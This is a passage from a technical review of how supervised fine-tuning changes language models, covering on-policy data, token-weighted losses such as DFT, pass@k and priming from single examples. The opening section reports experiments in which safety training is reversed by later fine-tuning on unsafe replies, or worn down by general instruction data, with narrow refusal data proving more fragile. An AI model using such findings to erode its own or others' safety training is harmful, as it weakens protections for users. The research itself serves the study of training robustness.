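Huang and colleagues tested their theory on behaviours such as safety and positive tone. They fine-tuned the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B in stages of 8,192 examples, with three random seeds. In one experiment, the first stage taught the model safe replies to harmful requests and the second taught unsafe replies. Others started with harmful advice and then taught benign advice, or switched between positive and negative film reviews. (They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety tests because its released version already had safety training.)

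In the second stage, the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted. Harmful behaviour was as easy to undo as safe behaviour. These results are consistent with a rebound force that changes sign with the model's state, but they are weak evidence for one, because the second-stage data directly taught the opposite behaviour and almost any theory would predict a reversal.

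A second experiment varied how narrow the safe replies were, using Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. There were four levels of diversity:

| Data | Safe replies in the first stage |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | one refusal sentence for every prompt |
| Diversified template | a random choice of 10 refusal sentences |
| Standard | replies written by Qwen3-8B |
| Style-diversified | the standard replies rewritten in 10 styles, such as poetic or technical |

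Models trained on more diverse replies became safer in the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on narrower replies lost safety faster when compared at the same safety rate. The order was the same when the second stage used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset not focused on safety.

The Alpaca result is more informative, since the data didn't deliberately teach unsafe replies. It still doesn't isolate the rebound force, because Alpaca's responses do what the user asks, and training on them may directly make refusal less likely. The four datasets also differ in length and content as well as diversity. A model that has learned only one refusal sentence may have learned less about which requests are harmful.

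A third stage trained the models on the first-stage data again. Those with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster, although all the models began the third stage within 0.005 of their original score for safety and sentiment, and within 0.03 for harmful advice. The first stage also had a lasting effect on the probabilities. For one seed of Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe replies was −1.376 before any safety training. After safety training and its reversal, it was −1.152 if the first stage had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. Two models with the same J can therefore respond differently to the same data, because their g⁺ and g⁻ differ.

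Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, because the distributions and the kernel are too large to compute for models of this size. They call their results "consistency evidence", meaning that the observed trends match the theory's qualitative predictions.

### Data from the model and data from elsewhere

Most research on the question compares training on on-policy completions, which the model being trained samples itself, with training on off-policy ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes ordinary SFT as off-policy because its completions come from an outside source. The comparisons run for many steps and usually test the model on new questions, so they can't confirm the one-step formula, but they can show whether training on correct but unfamiliar solutions tends to do more harm than training on the model's own.

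*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) fairly directly compares training on newly generated responses with training on responses generated in advance. The goal was to shorten a model's reasoning. At each step, the model wrote eight responses per question and was trained only on the correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens. Accuracy held steady while the responses became much shorter. A variant used the same filter but generated the data for 50 steps in advance, then repeated this seven times. Its accuracy fell substantially, and its responses shortened only modestly.

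The first result matches the theory if J is the chance of an answer that is both correct and short enough. The second is more surprising, because the variant's data also came from the model, at most one round earlier. Either the data went stale quickly or some other difference between the two training schedules mattered.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one correct solution per mathematics problem, taken either from a copy of the same model after reinforcement learning or from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.7 to 51.3 with the copy's solutions and to 50.3 with Qwen3-14B's, so solutions from a different model didn't lower accuracy.

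The choice of source mattered more on tasks outside mathematics, where solutions from the model related to the student worked better. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, training on these raised the student's score from 9.2 to 19.4, while training on solutions from Qwen3-14B lowered it to 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the 1.1 probably reflects answers in the wrong format more than lost knowledge. The best dataset took 70% of its solutions from the related model and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

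Hou and colleagues also found that adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers to 39,000 correct ones further improved results outside mathematics. They suggest that the wrong solutions still contain useful steps. This doesn't contradict the result on unfiltered samples, which concerns one step on a model's own output for one prompt, but it shows that we can infer little from that result about what a model can learn over a long training run.

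Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) provide the clearest evidence against a general on-policy advantage in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, and changed one design choice at a time. Across three reasoning tasks, a 1-billion-parameter Llama student reached at best 72% accuracy when it trained on its own text and 73% when it trained on the teacher's.

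The measure of mismatch between student and teacher made a bigger difference. Forward KL, which uses the SFT residual with the teacher's probabilities in place of the one-hot vector, gave 71–73% with either kind of text. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the student's text. Forgetting of other skills depended mainly on the learning rate. Text from the student did help consistently on harder versions of an arithmetic task.

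The on-policy training in this experiment differs from the kind in the proof. The student's text supplies only the prefixes, the teacher supplies the targets, and nothing filters out wrong answers. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that self-written text is better in itself, but not against the result on a model's own correct samples. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) used reverse KL to train a model that handles text and images, and found a small on-policy advantage. After 50 updates, the average score rose from 67.6 to 69.8 with the student's responses and to 68.6 with the teachers'.

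*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that was weaker than its students. A preliminary round of SFT on the teacher's solutions lowered the best score that students later reached by 6.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter student, 15.7 for the 7-billion and 19.4 for the 14-billion. One pass through the data was enough to bring every student down to about the teacher's level. Scores fell more for more capable students, as the theory would suggest, but a weak teacher also makes many mistakes, and copying them would have a similar effect.

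### Choosing solutions that fit the student

If unfamiliar solutions are the problem, it should help to train on correct solutions to which the student already assigns high probability. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested this with GRAPE, which collects responses to each question from several models and keeps those to which the student assigns the highest probability.

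With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, the average score on coding and mathematics tests was 41.5. Training on responses from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B gave 38.8. A random selection three times the size gave 31.7, lower than the 36.8 from the original dataset. Training on more correct solutions can therefore leave a model worse than training on fewer, if the solutions suit it badly.

In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later found almost the opposite. They gave every selection method the same 5,000 mathematics problems, each with 33 solutions from 11 teachers. When each method chose one solution per problem, GRAPE did worse than random choice for all three students. The scores below are the percentage of problems answered correctly in at least one of five attempts.

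| Student | Before SFT | Random choice | GRAPE | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.7 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 23.4 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 26.3 |

LARK, the paper's proposed method, selects solutions on which the student's loss should fall fastest. The tokens in these solutions had an average probability of 0.282 under the 7-billion-parameter student, compared with 0.449 for all the candidates. The most useful solutions were therefore less familiar to the student than average. Even training on randomly chosen solutions from other models improved all three students.

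The formula helps to explain how both results can be true. A completion that is likely under the student tends to share much of its text with the student's own correct answers, so its gradient is less likely to oppose g⁺. But its residuals are also small, so the step changes little. Choosing likely solutions therefore reduces both the risk of harm and the amount learned. Which effect matters more depends on how much the student can already do and on what else is in the pool. Probability under the student is only a rough substitute for the inner product g_u · (g⁺ − g⁻), which none of these papers measured.

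### Early drops in accuracy

Small models often get worse when they start to learn from a strong reasoning model's long solutions. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on DeepSeek-R1 solutions with verified answers. After 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy on mathematics tests had fallen to about a quarter of its original level, and Qwen2.5-14B's had fallen from 50% to 45%.

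Training on more data reversed the drop for most models. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its starting point after 16,000 examples, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest models never fully recovered. After 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B was at 11%, down from 14% at the start, and Gemma-3-1B was at 15%, down from 24%.

Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate over longer responses. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of responses in which Qwen models reconsidered their own reasoning rose from below 5% to about 75%, but the models could not yet use this careful style well. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 30%.

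This fits the decomposition of J into token probabilities and later success. Q is the *student's* chance of finishing correctly after a token, so an opening that leads the teacher to the right answer can lead the student to a wrong one. Suppose a student uses its own style 95% of the time and the teacher's style 5% of the time, and solves 50% of problems in its own style but only 10% in the teacher's. J is then 0.48. If training raises the use of the teacher's style to 15% and changes nothing else, J falls to 0.44. To bring J back to 0.48, the student's success rate in the teacher's style would have to rise from 10% to about 37%. Training eventually improves that success rate too, which would explain the recovery.

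A more extreme change of style caused a larger drop. *ORION* (2025) trained models to reason in Mentalese, a compact symbolic language. SFT lowered average accuracy by 35.5 percentage points, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. The paper's explanation is that models often check and correct themselves after words like "wait", and the compact style leaves no room for such words.

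Stronger models can gain much more accuracy from the same kind of data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Ren of the learning-dynamics thesis) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base for eight passes over about 20,000 long solutions with verified answers. The model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 77.8% to 95.1%, with at most a brief dip at the start. The solutions came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, but solutions from DeepSeek-R1 worked about as well. InternLM2.5-20B, from a different family, improved from 53.7% to 80.3%.

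In the same experiments, training on solutions from the NuminaMath dataset lowered the MATH500 scores of these two models to 74.8% and 45.7%. The paper describes these solutions as low in quality, so the drop may be due to their content rather than the predicted harm from solutions unfamiliar to the student.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, also notes that most studies show correlations and not causes, because the properties of training solutions vary together. Longer solutions, for example, also tend to differ in structure, problem difficulty and which teacher wrote them. One result cited in the survey favours familiarity over correctness, finding that solutions paraphrased by a language model, some with errors, can be better training data than human-written ones.

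### Success over many attempts

SFT can raise the average success probability and still lower it on some questions. The usual way to see this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. For a single prompt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − J)^k

On a single prompt, pass@k (the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct) always rises when J (the probability that one sampled answer is correct) rises. If the average pass@k over many prompts falls, J must have fallen on at least some of them, even if the average J rose. For example, suppose J is 0.5 on each of two prompts, and training changes it to 0.95 on one and 0.15 on the other. The average J rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but the average pass@4 falls from 0.94 to 0.74.

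*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. Pass@1, which is the average of J, kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined. The models increasingly gave the same solution to a question every time. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late copy of the model recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k and improved pass@1.

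So J fell on some test questions as training on other questions continued. The effect was milder when Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a larger and more varied set of DeepSeek-R1 solutions. In that case, pass@k improved more slowly than pass@1 but didn't fall.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that training reduces diversity in this way. In the models it tested, pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. But those models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the results don't establish whether SFT reduces diversity. Yu, Guo and colleagues cite other studies in which SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

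One experiment by RRV and colleagues comes close to testing the distinction in the proof, because all the training solutions came from the model itself, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They compared STaR, a self-training method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, with SFT on solutions the same model wrote when prompted to use a particular problem-solving strategy, such as working backwards. They trained on grade-school problems and tested on six harder mathematics benchmarks.

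| Training data | Average pass@1 (%) | Average pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08 | 46.30 |
| STaR | 13.02 | 46.32 |
| One strategy-guided solution per question | 9.25 | 46.92 |

The model wrote the strategy-guided solutions and they were correct, but they were not on-policy for the plain question, because the model would seldom have solved the problem that way without the extra instructions. Pass@1 fell, consistent with the formula's result for correct but unlikely answers, while pass@64 rose slightly. With 64 different solutions per question, pass@1 was 11.50%, slightly above its starting value.

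## How a token's probability sets the size of its push

Under NLL, the standard SFT loss, the push on a training token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability before the step. This is the token's entry in the residual. The push is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01.

A few unlikely tokens can therefore account for most of a step. Suppose a training completion has 95 tokens with probability 0.99 and five with probability 0.05. The total push is 0.95 from the 95 likely tokens and 4.75 from the five unlikely ones, so the unlikely tokens contribute 83% of the whole. Whether the step helps depends largely on what those five tokens are.

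### A family of losses

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared NLL with other losses that depend only on p. Many of them have the form

loss = (1 − p^a) / a

where a is a positive number. As a approaches zero, this becomes −log p, which is NLL. With a = 1, it is simply 1 − p.

The push follows from the chain rule. The loss changes with p at the rate −p^(a−1), and p changes with each logit at the rate p times that logit's entry in the residual. Training moves the logits in the direction that lowers the loss, so the minus sign disappears:

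push on all the logits = p^a × residual

push on the training token's own logit = p^a × (1 − p)

(Li and colleagues print this expression as the gradient of the loss. It is actually the descent direction, and the gradient has the opposite sign.)

| Loss | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 − p | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| NLL, only on tokens with p of at least 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

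With the loss 1 − p, the push is largest at p = 0.5, and a very unlikely token gets no larger a push than a nearly certain one. The five unlikely tokens in the example contribute 20% of the total push instead of 83%. In general, the push peaks at p = a/(a + 1), so with a = 10 it is largest for tokens with a probability of about 0.91.

At a single prefix, the factor p^a multiplies the whole residual, so it acts like a smaller learning rate. It can't make a harmful push helpful. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) makes this point about every method that gives tokens non-negative weights. In the running example, a step on B with the loss 1 − p still lowers J, but only a hundredth as much as under NLL. In a longer completion, the factor differs from token to token, so it also changes the direction of the step.

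### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at the same change by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a completion y and receives a reward R(y), and training follows the gradient of the average reward:

∇(average reward) = average over sampled y of [R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

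This is the policy gradient. SFT uses one fixed completion, y\*, and samples nothing. To write its gradient in the same form, Wu and colleagues multiply and divide by the model's probability:

∇ log π(y\* | x) = sum over all y of π(y | x) × [(1 if y = y\*, otherwise 0) / π(y | x)] × ∇ log π(y | x)

The part in square brackets takes the place of the reward. SFT is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning in which a completion that exactly matches the training completion gets a reward of 1 divided by its probability, and every other completion gets zero, even if it is correct. In the running example, the reward for B would be 1/0.01 = 100 if B is the training answer, and the reward for A would be 1/0.60 = 1.67 if A is the training answer.

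The push on any logit never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token is. Wu and colleagues argue that dividing by a small probability makes the gradient excessively large and the training unstable, but this doesn't follow from the identity, which is correct. A model that samples B 1% of the time and gets a reward of 100 for it earns an average reward of 1, so the rarity of the answer cancels the size of the reward. Estimating this average by sampling would be very noisy, but SFT computes it exactly.

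The comparison is still useful because it shows that reinforcement learning with a fixed reward weights each completion by its probability, while SFT weights rare and common completions equally.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, p. This requires changing only one line of code. The program treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient of the log-probability becomes p × ∇ log p, which equals ∇p. DFT therefore takes the same step as training on the loss 1 − p.

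The derivation concerns whole completions, but DFT weights individual tokens, because the probability of a long completion is usually too small to serve as a weight. Wu and colleagues tried both on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. At the learning rate they used, weighting by the probability of the whole completion, which follows the derivation exactly, left average accuracy at 15.8%, about where it started. Weighting each token by its own probability raised it to 31.6%.

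In theory, weighting whole completions by their probability is attractive because the steps on all the correct completions then add up to a step along the gradient of J. In the running example, one unweighted NLL step on A and one on B together lower J by 0.038 per unit of learning rate, to first order. If each step is weighted by its answer's probability, they raise J by 0.056 instead. DFT loses this property for longer answers, and a typical dataset contains only one correct answer per question anyway.

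In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath dataset and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. All five models were more accurate with DFT than with SFT, by 1.4 to 13.6 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gain was 9.0 points instead of 13.6 when the training solutions came from DeepSeek-R1.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, the result reversed. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. This suggests that dividing by the probability is not simply a defect, since removing it did not help here. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that DFT teaches new facts poorly because it reinforces answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

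### One-Token Rollout

*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds sampling to SFT. At each prefix in the training completion, the program samples 256 candidates for the next token from the model, at a temperature of 1.3 to make unlikely tokens somewhat more common. A candidate gets a reward of 1 if it matches the dataset's token and −0.1 if it doesn't. The program then updates the model using the policy gradient. Training takes about as long as SFT because each candidate is only one token long.

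Without the penalty for wrong tokens, the weight on the dataset's token is the share of candidates that match it. As Ming and colleagues point out, this share estimates p, so the method approximates DFT. Very unlikely tokens often contribute nothing. At a temperature of 1, a token with probability 0.001 would be missing from all 256 candidates about 77% of the time.

Ming and colleagues consider the penalty crucial, but on average it does little that a larger reward wouldn't do. At a temperature of 1, the average push is

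average push = (1 + 0.1) × p × residual

because the pushes from all the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. Penalising wrong tokens by 0.1 is then the same, on average, as raising the reward for the right one from 1 to 1.1. At a temperature of 1.3, the penalty also makes the model's predictions slightly more peaked. A positive reward for wrong tokens would flatten them instead, which may be why training became unstable when Ming and colleagues tried a reward of 0.1.

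The penalty had little measured effect on mathematics, raising the average score from 35.3 to 35.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and leaving it at 45.6 for Qwen3-4B. The full method beat SFT on all five models that Ming and colleagues trained on 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. It gained 1.2 to 2.9 points over SFT on four of them and 8.6 points on Qwen3-4B, which SFT had made worse than the base model.

Ming and colleagues attribute the gains to on-policy data, but the smaller weight on unlikely tokens could explain them equally well, since the average step is close to a DFT step, which involves no sampling. The data is also only partly on-policy, because the model samples the tokens but the prefixes still come from the dataset.

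### Mathematics, medicine and unfamiliar puzzles

Li and colleagues tested when the loss 1 − p works better than NLL. They chose three kinds of task according to the average probability the models gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 to 0.6 for medical questions, and at most 0.07 for puzzles in which the model has to read large letters made of smaller characters.

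For mathematics, they trained four models for one pass over 67,000 NuminaMath solutions. The scores below are average accuracies on five benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | Before training | NLL | 1 − p | NLL, only on tokens with p of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
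| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

NLL improved accuracy much less than the other two losses, and it could lower accuracy on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 6.0% to 2.7% under NLL but rose to 8.8% under each of the others. The test has only 30 problems, and under NLL the number of correct answers fell from about 29 in 480 attempts to about 13.

The version in the last column keeps the NLL push for every token above the threshold and ignores the rest, yet it does about as well as 1 − p. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out the unlikely tokens, and the shape of the curve above 0.2 seems to matter little. In another test, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on only the most probable 10% of tokens also beat ordinary NLL on all tokens. The model can learn little that is new from those tokens, so much of the gain probably comes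 from reinforcing what it could already do.

On medical questions, the two losses' average scores over ten benchmarks were nearly equal, differing by at most 1.7 points for each of four models. The gaps on individual benchmarks were much larger. With Llama-3.1-8B, 1 − p scored 13 points higher than the other loss on the medical part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 10 points lower on one set of clinical questions.

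NLL was clearly better than the loss 1 − p on the puzzles. After training with NLL, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them exactly, up from zero. With 1 − p, none of the four models solved any, and their answers became less similar to the correct text than before training.

The slow start under 1 − p helps explain this failure. In the running example, with a learning rate of 1, it took five NLL steps on B to bring its probability above 0.5. With the loss 1 − p, it would take roughly 90, because the push starts a hundred times smaller. Li and colleagues also measured the average probability of the training tokens after fine-tuning. The loss 1 − p is meant to maximise this average, but on the puzzles NLL raised it further.

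Other tasks showed the same pattern. On programming, which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B already knew well, 1 − p averaged 77.8% and NLL 74.7%. On questions in seven languages with little training data, such as Wolof and Yoruba, NLL led by 4.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.9 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Li and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the same task. After training on general instructions, a judge preferred the 1 − p model's answers to the NLL model's 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. They take this as evidence that 1 − p suits more capable models. However, the learning rate was 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, so size may not be the only cause.

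### Noise or new information

An unlikely training token may be a mistake, an arbitrary choice of words, or exactly what the model needs to learn, and its probability alone isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and only one of them is right. The table shows how much one step changes the right token's probability, per unit of learning rate, under the identity kernel.

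| Training token | Change under NLL | Change under 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| The likely token, which is right | +0.064 | +0.051 |
| The unlikely token, which is wrong | −0.256 | −0.051 |
| The unlikely token, which is right | +0.256 | +0.051 |

NLL takes a large step on the unlikely token whether the data is right or wrong. If the data is wrong and the model was right, the step does four times as much harm as a step on the right token does good. If the data is right, the same step corrects the model. The loss 1 − p reduces both the harm and the correction by the same factor.

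Whether NLL or 1 − p is the better choice therefore depends on how often the data is wrong where it disagrees with the model. Suppose the likely token is right, but the dataset contains the wrong one in some fraction of cases. NLL improves the model faster when that fraction is below about 6%, and 1 − p improves it faster when the fraction is higher. At 30%, NLL makes the right token less likely on average, while 1 − p still makes it more likely.

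Li and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for the first instant of training. Their proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, including an identity kernel. The theorem supports 1 − p only for a capable model, and only when enough of the training tokens are wrong.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues varied the quality of the data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test on which it already scored 82%. With the original labels, training with NLL raised the score to 95.0% and training with 1 − p raised it to 93.4%. After they added what they describe as small amounts of label noise, the model scored 27.0% with NLL and 91.6% with 1 − p. The model was the same in both cases, so the label noise must have caused the reversal.

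The drop to 27% under NLL is puzzling, though, because guessing among four options would give 25%. If a minority of labels are wrong at random, a model that fits the data perfectly under NLL still gives the right answer the highest probability. Something else, such as unstable training or a systematic pattern in the wrong labels, may have contributed.

Several newer methods use a second signal besides probability, but in different ways. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) gives less weight to an unlikely training token when the model confidently predicts something else. RankTuner, a method described in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, gives such tokens more weight. EAFT therefore treats the token as a mistake, while RankTuner treats it as knowledge the model is missing.

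*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) proposes reducing the weight of both very likely and very unlikely tokens. This is less of a break with methods such as DFT than the paper suggests. DFT's weight only rises with probability, but its push, p(1 − p), already shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

### Replications and criticisms

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost exactly and also measured pass@16, the chance of success within 16 attempts.

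| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 64.1 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| PriFT, weights from the original model's probabilities | 39.7 | 68.6 |

DFT raised average accuracy by 15 points but lowered pass@16 by 10, so J must have risen on some problems and fallen on others. Wang and colleagues also found that after DFT the model put almost all its probability on one token at a large share of positions. This concentration raises average accuracy when the model's most likely answer is right, but leaves fewer alternatives when it is wrong. Sampling at a lower temperature might give part of the same benefit without training.

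DFT did worse when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with SFT in *Towards On-Policy SFT*. They trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions, chose the best learning rate for each method separately, and tested at a temperature of 0.3. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.1% before training, 23.9% after SFT and 17.1% after DFT. For two models that had already been through further training, SFT and DFT lowered the score by almost the same amount. The low temperature may have removed some of DFT's advantage, but the data and models also differed from those in the original experiments.

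Zhang and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the methods at one shared learning rate, because multiplying every token's loss by 2 is roughly the same as doubling the learning rate. This holds for plain gradient descent, but Adam largely cancels a constant factor. Wu and colleagues also found that DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates they tried. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) provides further evidence that step size doesn't fully explain the difference between DFT and SFT. The total parameter changes from the two methods had a cosine similarity of only about 0.55, while the changes from methods that filter or weight whole solutions by reward had a similarity of at least 0.97 with those from SFT.

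In controlled tests on synthetic tasks, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT could beat SFT when the examples were too hard for the small amount of data available, but that DFT was less able to fit highly complex data.

DFT can also leave a model with less room to improve. When Wang and colleagues continued training their models with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B-Base ended at 42.7% if it had started with SFT and 39.6% if it had started with DFT, although DFT had been well ahead before reinforcement learning. DFT kept its lead on a smaller model.

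Wang and colleagues trace these problems to a feedback loop. DFT takes its weights from the model it is training, so tokens that start out likely get more weight as they become likelier, while unlikely ones get less. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model whose training addressed the same drift by combining DFT weights with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions.

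PriFT breaks the loop by taking each token's weight from a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy and the model are identical at the start of training, so DFT and this version of PriFT take the same first step. The 15-point difference in pass@16 comes entirely from later steps.

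## What one new example does to other prompts

Training a model on one new text can change its answers to prompts on other subjects. Several experiments measure this by training on a single example and testing on other prompts. Hardly any stop after one step. Most repeat the example for tens of steps, often with the Adam optimiser, so they test the one-step theory only indirectly.

### A colour that spreads

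Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught models odd facts one at a time in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. One text, about hurricanes, ends by claiming that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water.

Their dataset, Outlandish, contains 1,320 short texts generated with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each is built around one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Every keyword has 110 texts, which range from plain true facts to randomly shuffled words. In a separate experiment for each text, Sun and colleagues replaced one of the eight examples in a batch with that text, for 20 consecutive steps during instruction fine-tuning or 40 during further training on Wikipedia. They used models from the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama families.

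To measure the spread, they used prompts that share the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

priming score = average over test prompts of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

A score of 1 means no change on average. Because the score is a ratio, it can be large even for a word that stays rare. For example, a rise in probability from one in ten million to one in 100,000 gives a score of 100. As a check, Sun and colleagues sampled short continuations from PaLM-2 and found that the keywords did appear more often.

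The probability that the model gave the keyword in the training text was the best predictor of the priming score among eight measurements taken before training, which included the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 spread to other prompts, while more likely ones spread very little. This pattern held in all three model families and was already visible after three presentations of the text, spaced 20 steps apart. It isn't a side effect of dividing by small starting probabilities, because all 110 texts for a given keyword share the same test prompts and the same starting probabilities on them.

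### What the kernel explains about priming

The kernel accounts for which other prompts make the keyword more likely after training. The words "the color of sand is" probably put the model in a state similar to the one just before "vermilion" in the training text, so raising the probability of "vermilion" there should also raise it after these words. Prompts about jobs or countries should produce less similar states, and Sun and colleagues found much weaker priming on them, though still some. The remaining priming fits Tomihari's point that training the output matrix slightly favours the training token on every prompt.

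It is harder to explain why rare keywords spread more. The first push on the keyword's logit is 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a keyword with probability 0.01 and 0.9999 for one with probability 0.0001. These pushes are nearly equal, but only the second keyword is below the priming threshold.

A better candidate is the total rise in the keyword's logit, relative to the others, over the whole run. A keyword that starts at a probability of 0.00001 needs a rise of 13.7 to reach 0.9, while one that starts at 0.1 needs only 4.4. If 30% of the rise carries over to another prompt, the keyword's odds there are multiplied by about 61 in the first case and 3.7 in the second.

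Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea by tracking the first five training steps. If a fixed share of the keyword's rise carried over to other prompts, a text whose keyword rose quickly in its own context would also cause priming quickly. This was true in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, so in those models the share must vary from text to text. They describe the mechanism as unknown. They found a much weaker link between surprise and priming when they put the text in the prompt without training on it.

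### Two ways to reduce priming

One way to reduce priming is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, a sentence claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a longer one that first mentions a bright red-orange colour. Sun and colleagues tried this on 48 of the texts that had caused the most priming. The priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original claim. Simply rewording the texts reduced priming less.

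They take this as strong evidence that a low keyword probability causes priming. However, the score counts only the keyword. The rewritten sentence moves much of the surprise from the keyword to "red-orange", so training may now make "red-orange" more likely in other prompts instead.

The other remedy discards the largest 8% of the parameter changes at the end of training and keeps the rest. In PaLM-2, this lowered the priming score by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. When Sun and colleagues did the opposite and kept only the largest 15%, the model remembered the text and the priming remained. The model therefore seems able to remember the text with quite different subsets of the changes, but priming depends mainly on the largest ones.

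### Forecasting what one correction will break

An update can also make a model fail questions it used to answer correctly. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict which ones. They took a question that a model had answered wrongly, trained the model on the right answer for 30 steps (100 if they trained only the output layer), and retested it on examples from 36 older tasks. Their models, BART0 and FLAN-T5, had 400 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

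In one case, after FLAN-T5 learned the right answer to a question about research methods, it stopped classifying "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates.

| First token of the answer | Logit change on the corrected question | Logit on the old question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −3.38 | −2.30 → −2.56 |
| "duplicates" | −3.78 | −2.23 → −2.63 |

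Both tokens were already very unlikely to appear in answer to the research question, so the large falls did no harm there. About a tenth of each fall carried over to the old question, where the two tokens were nearly tied, and "not" moved ahead.

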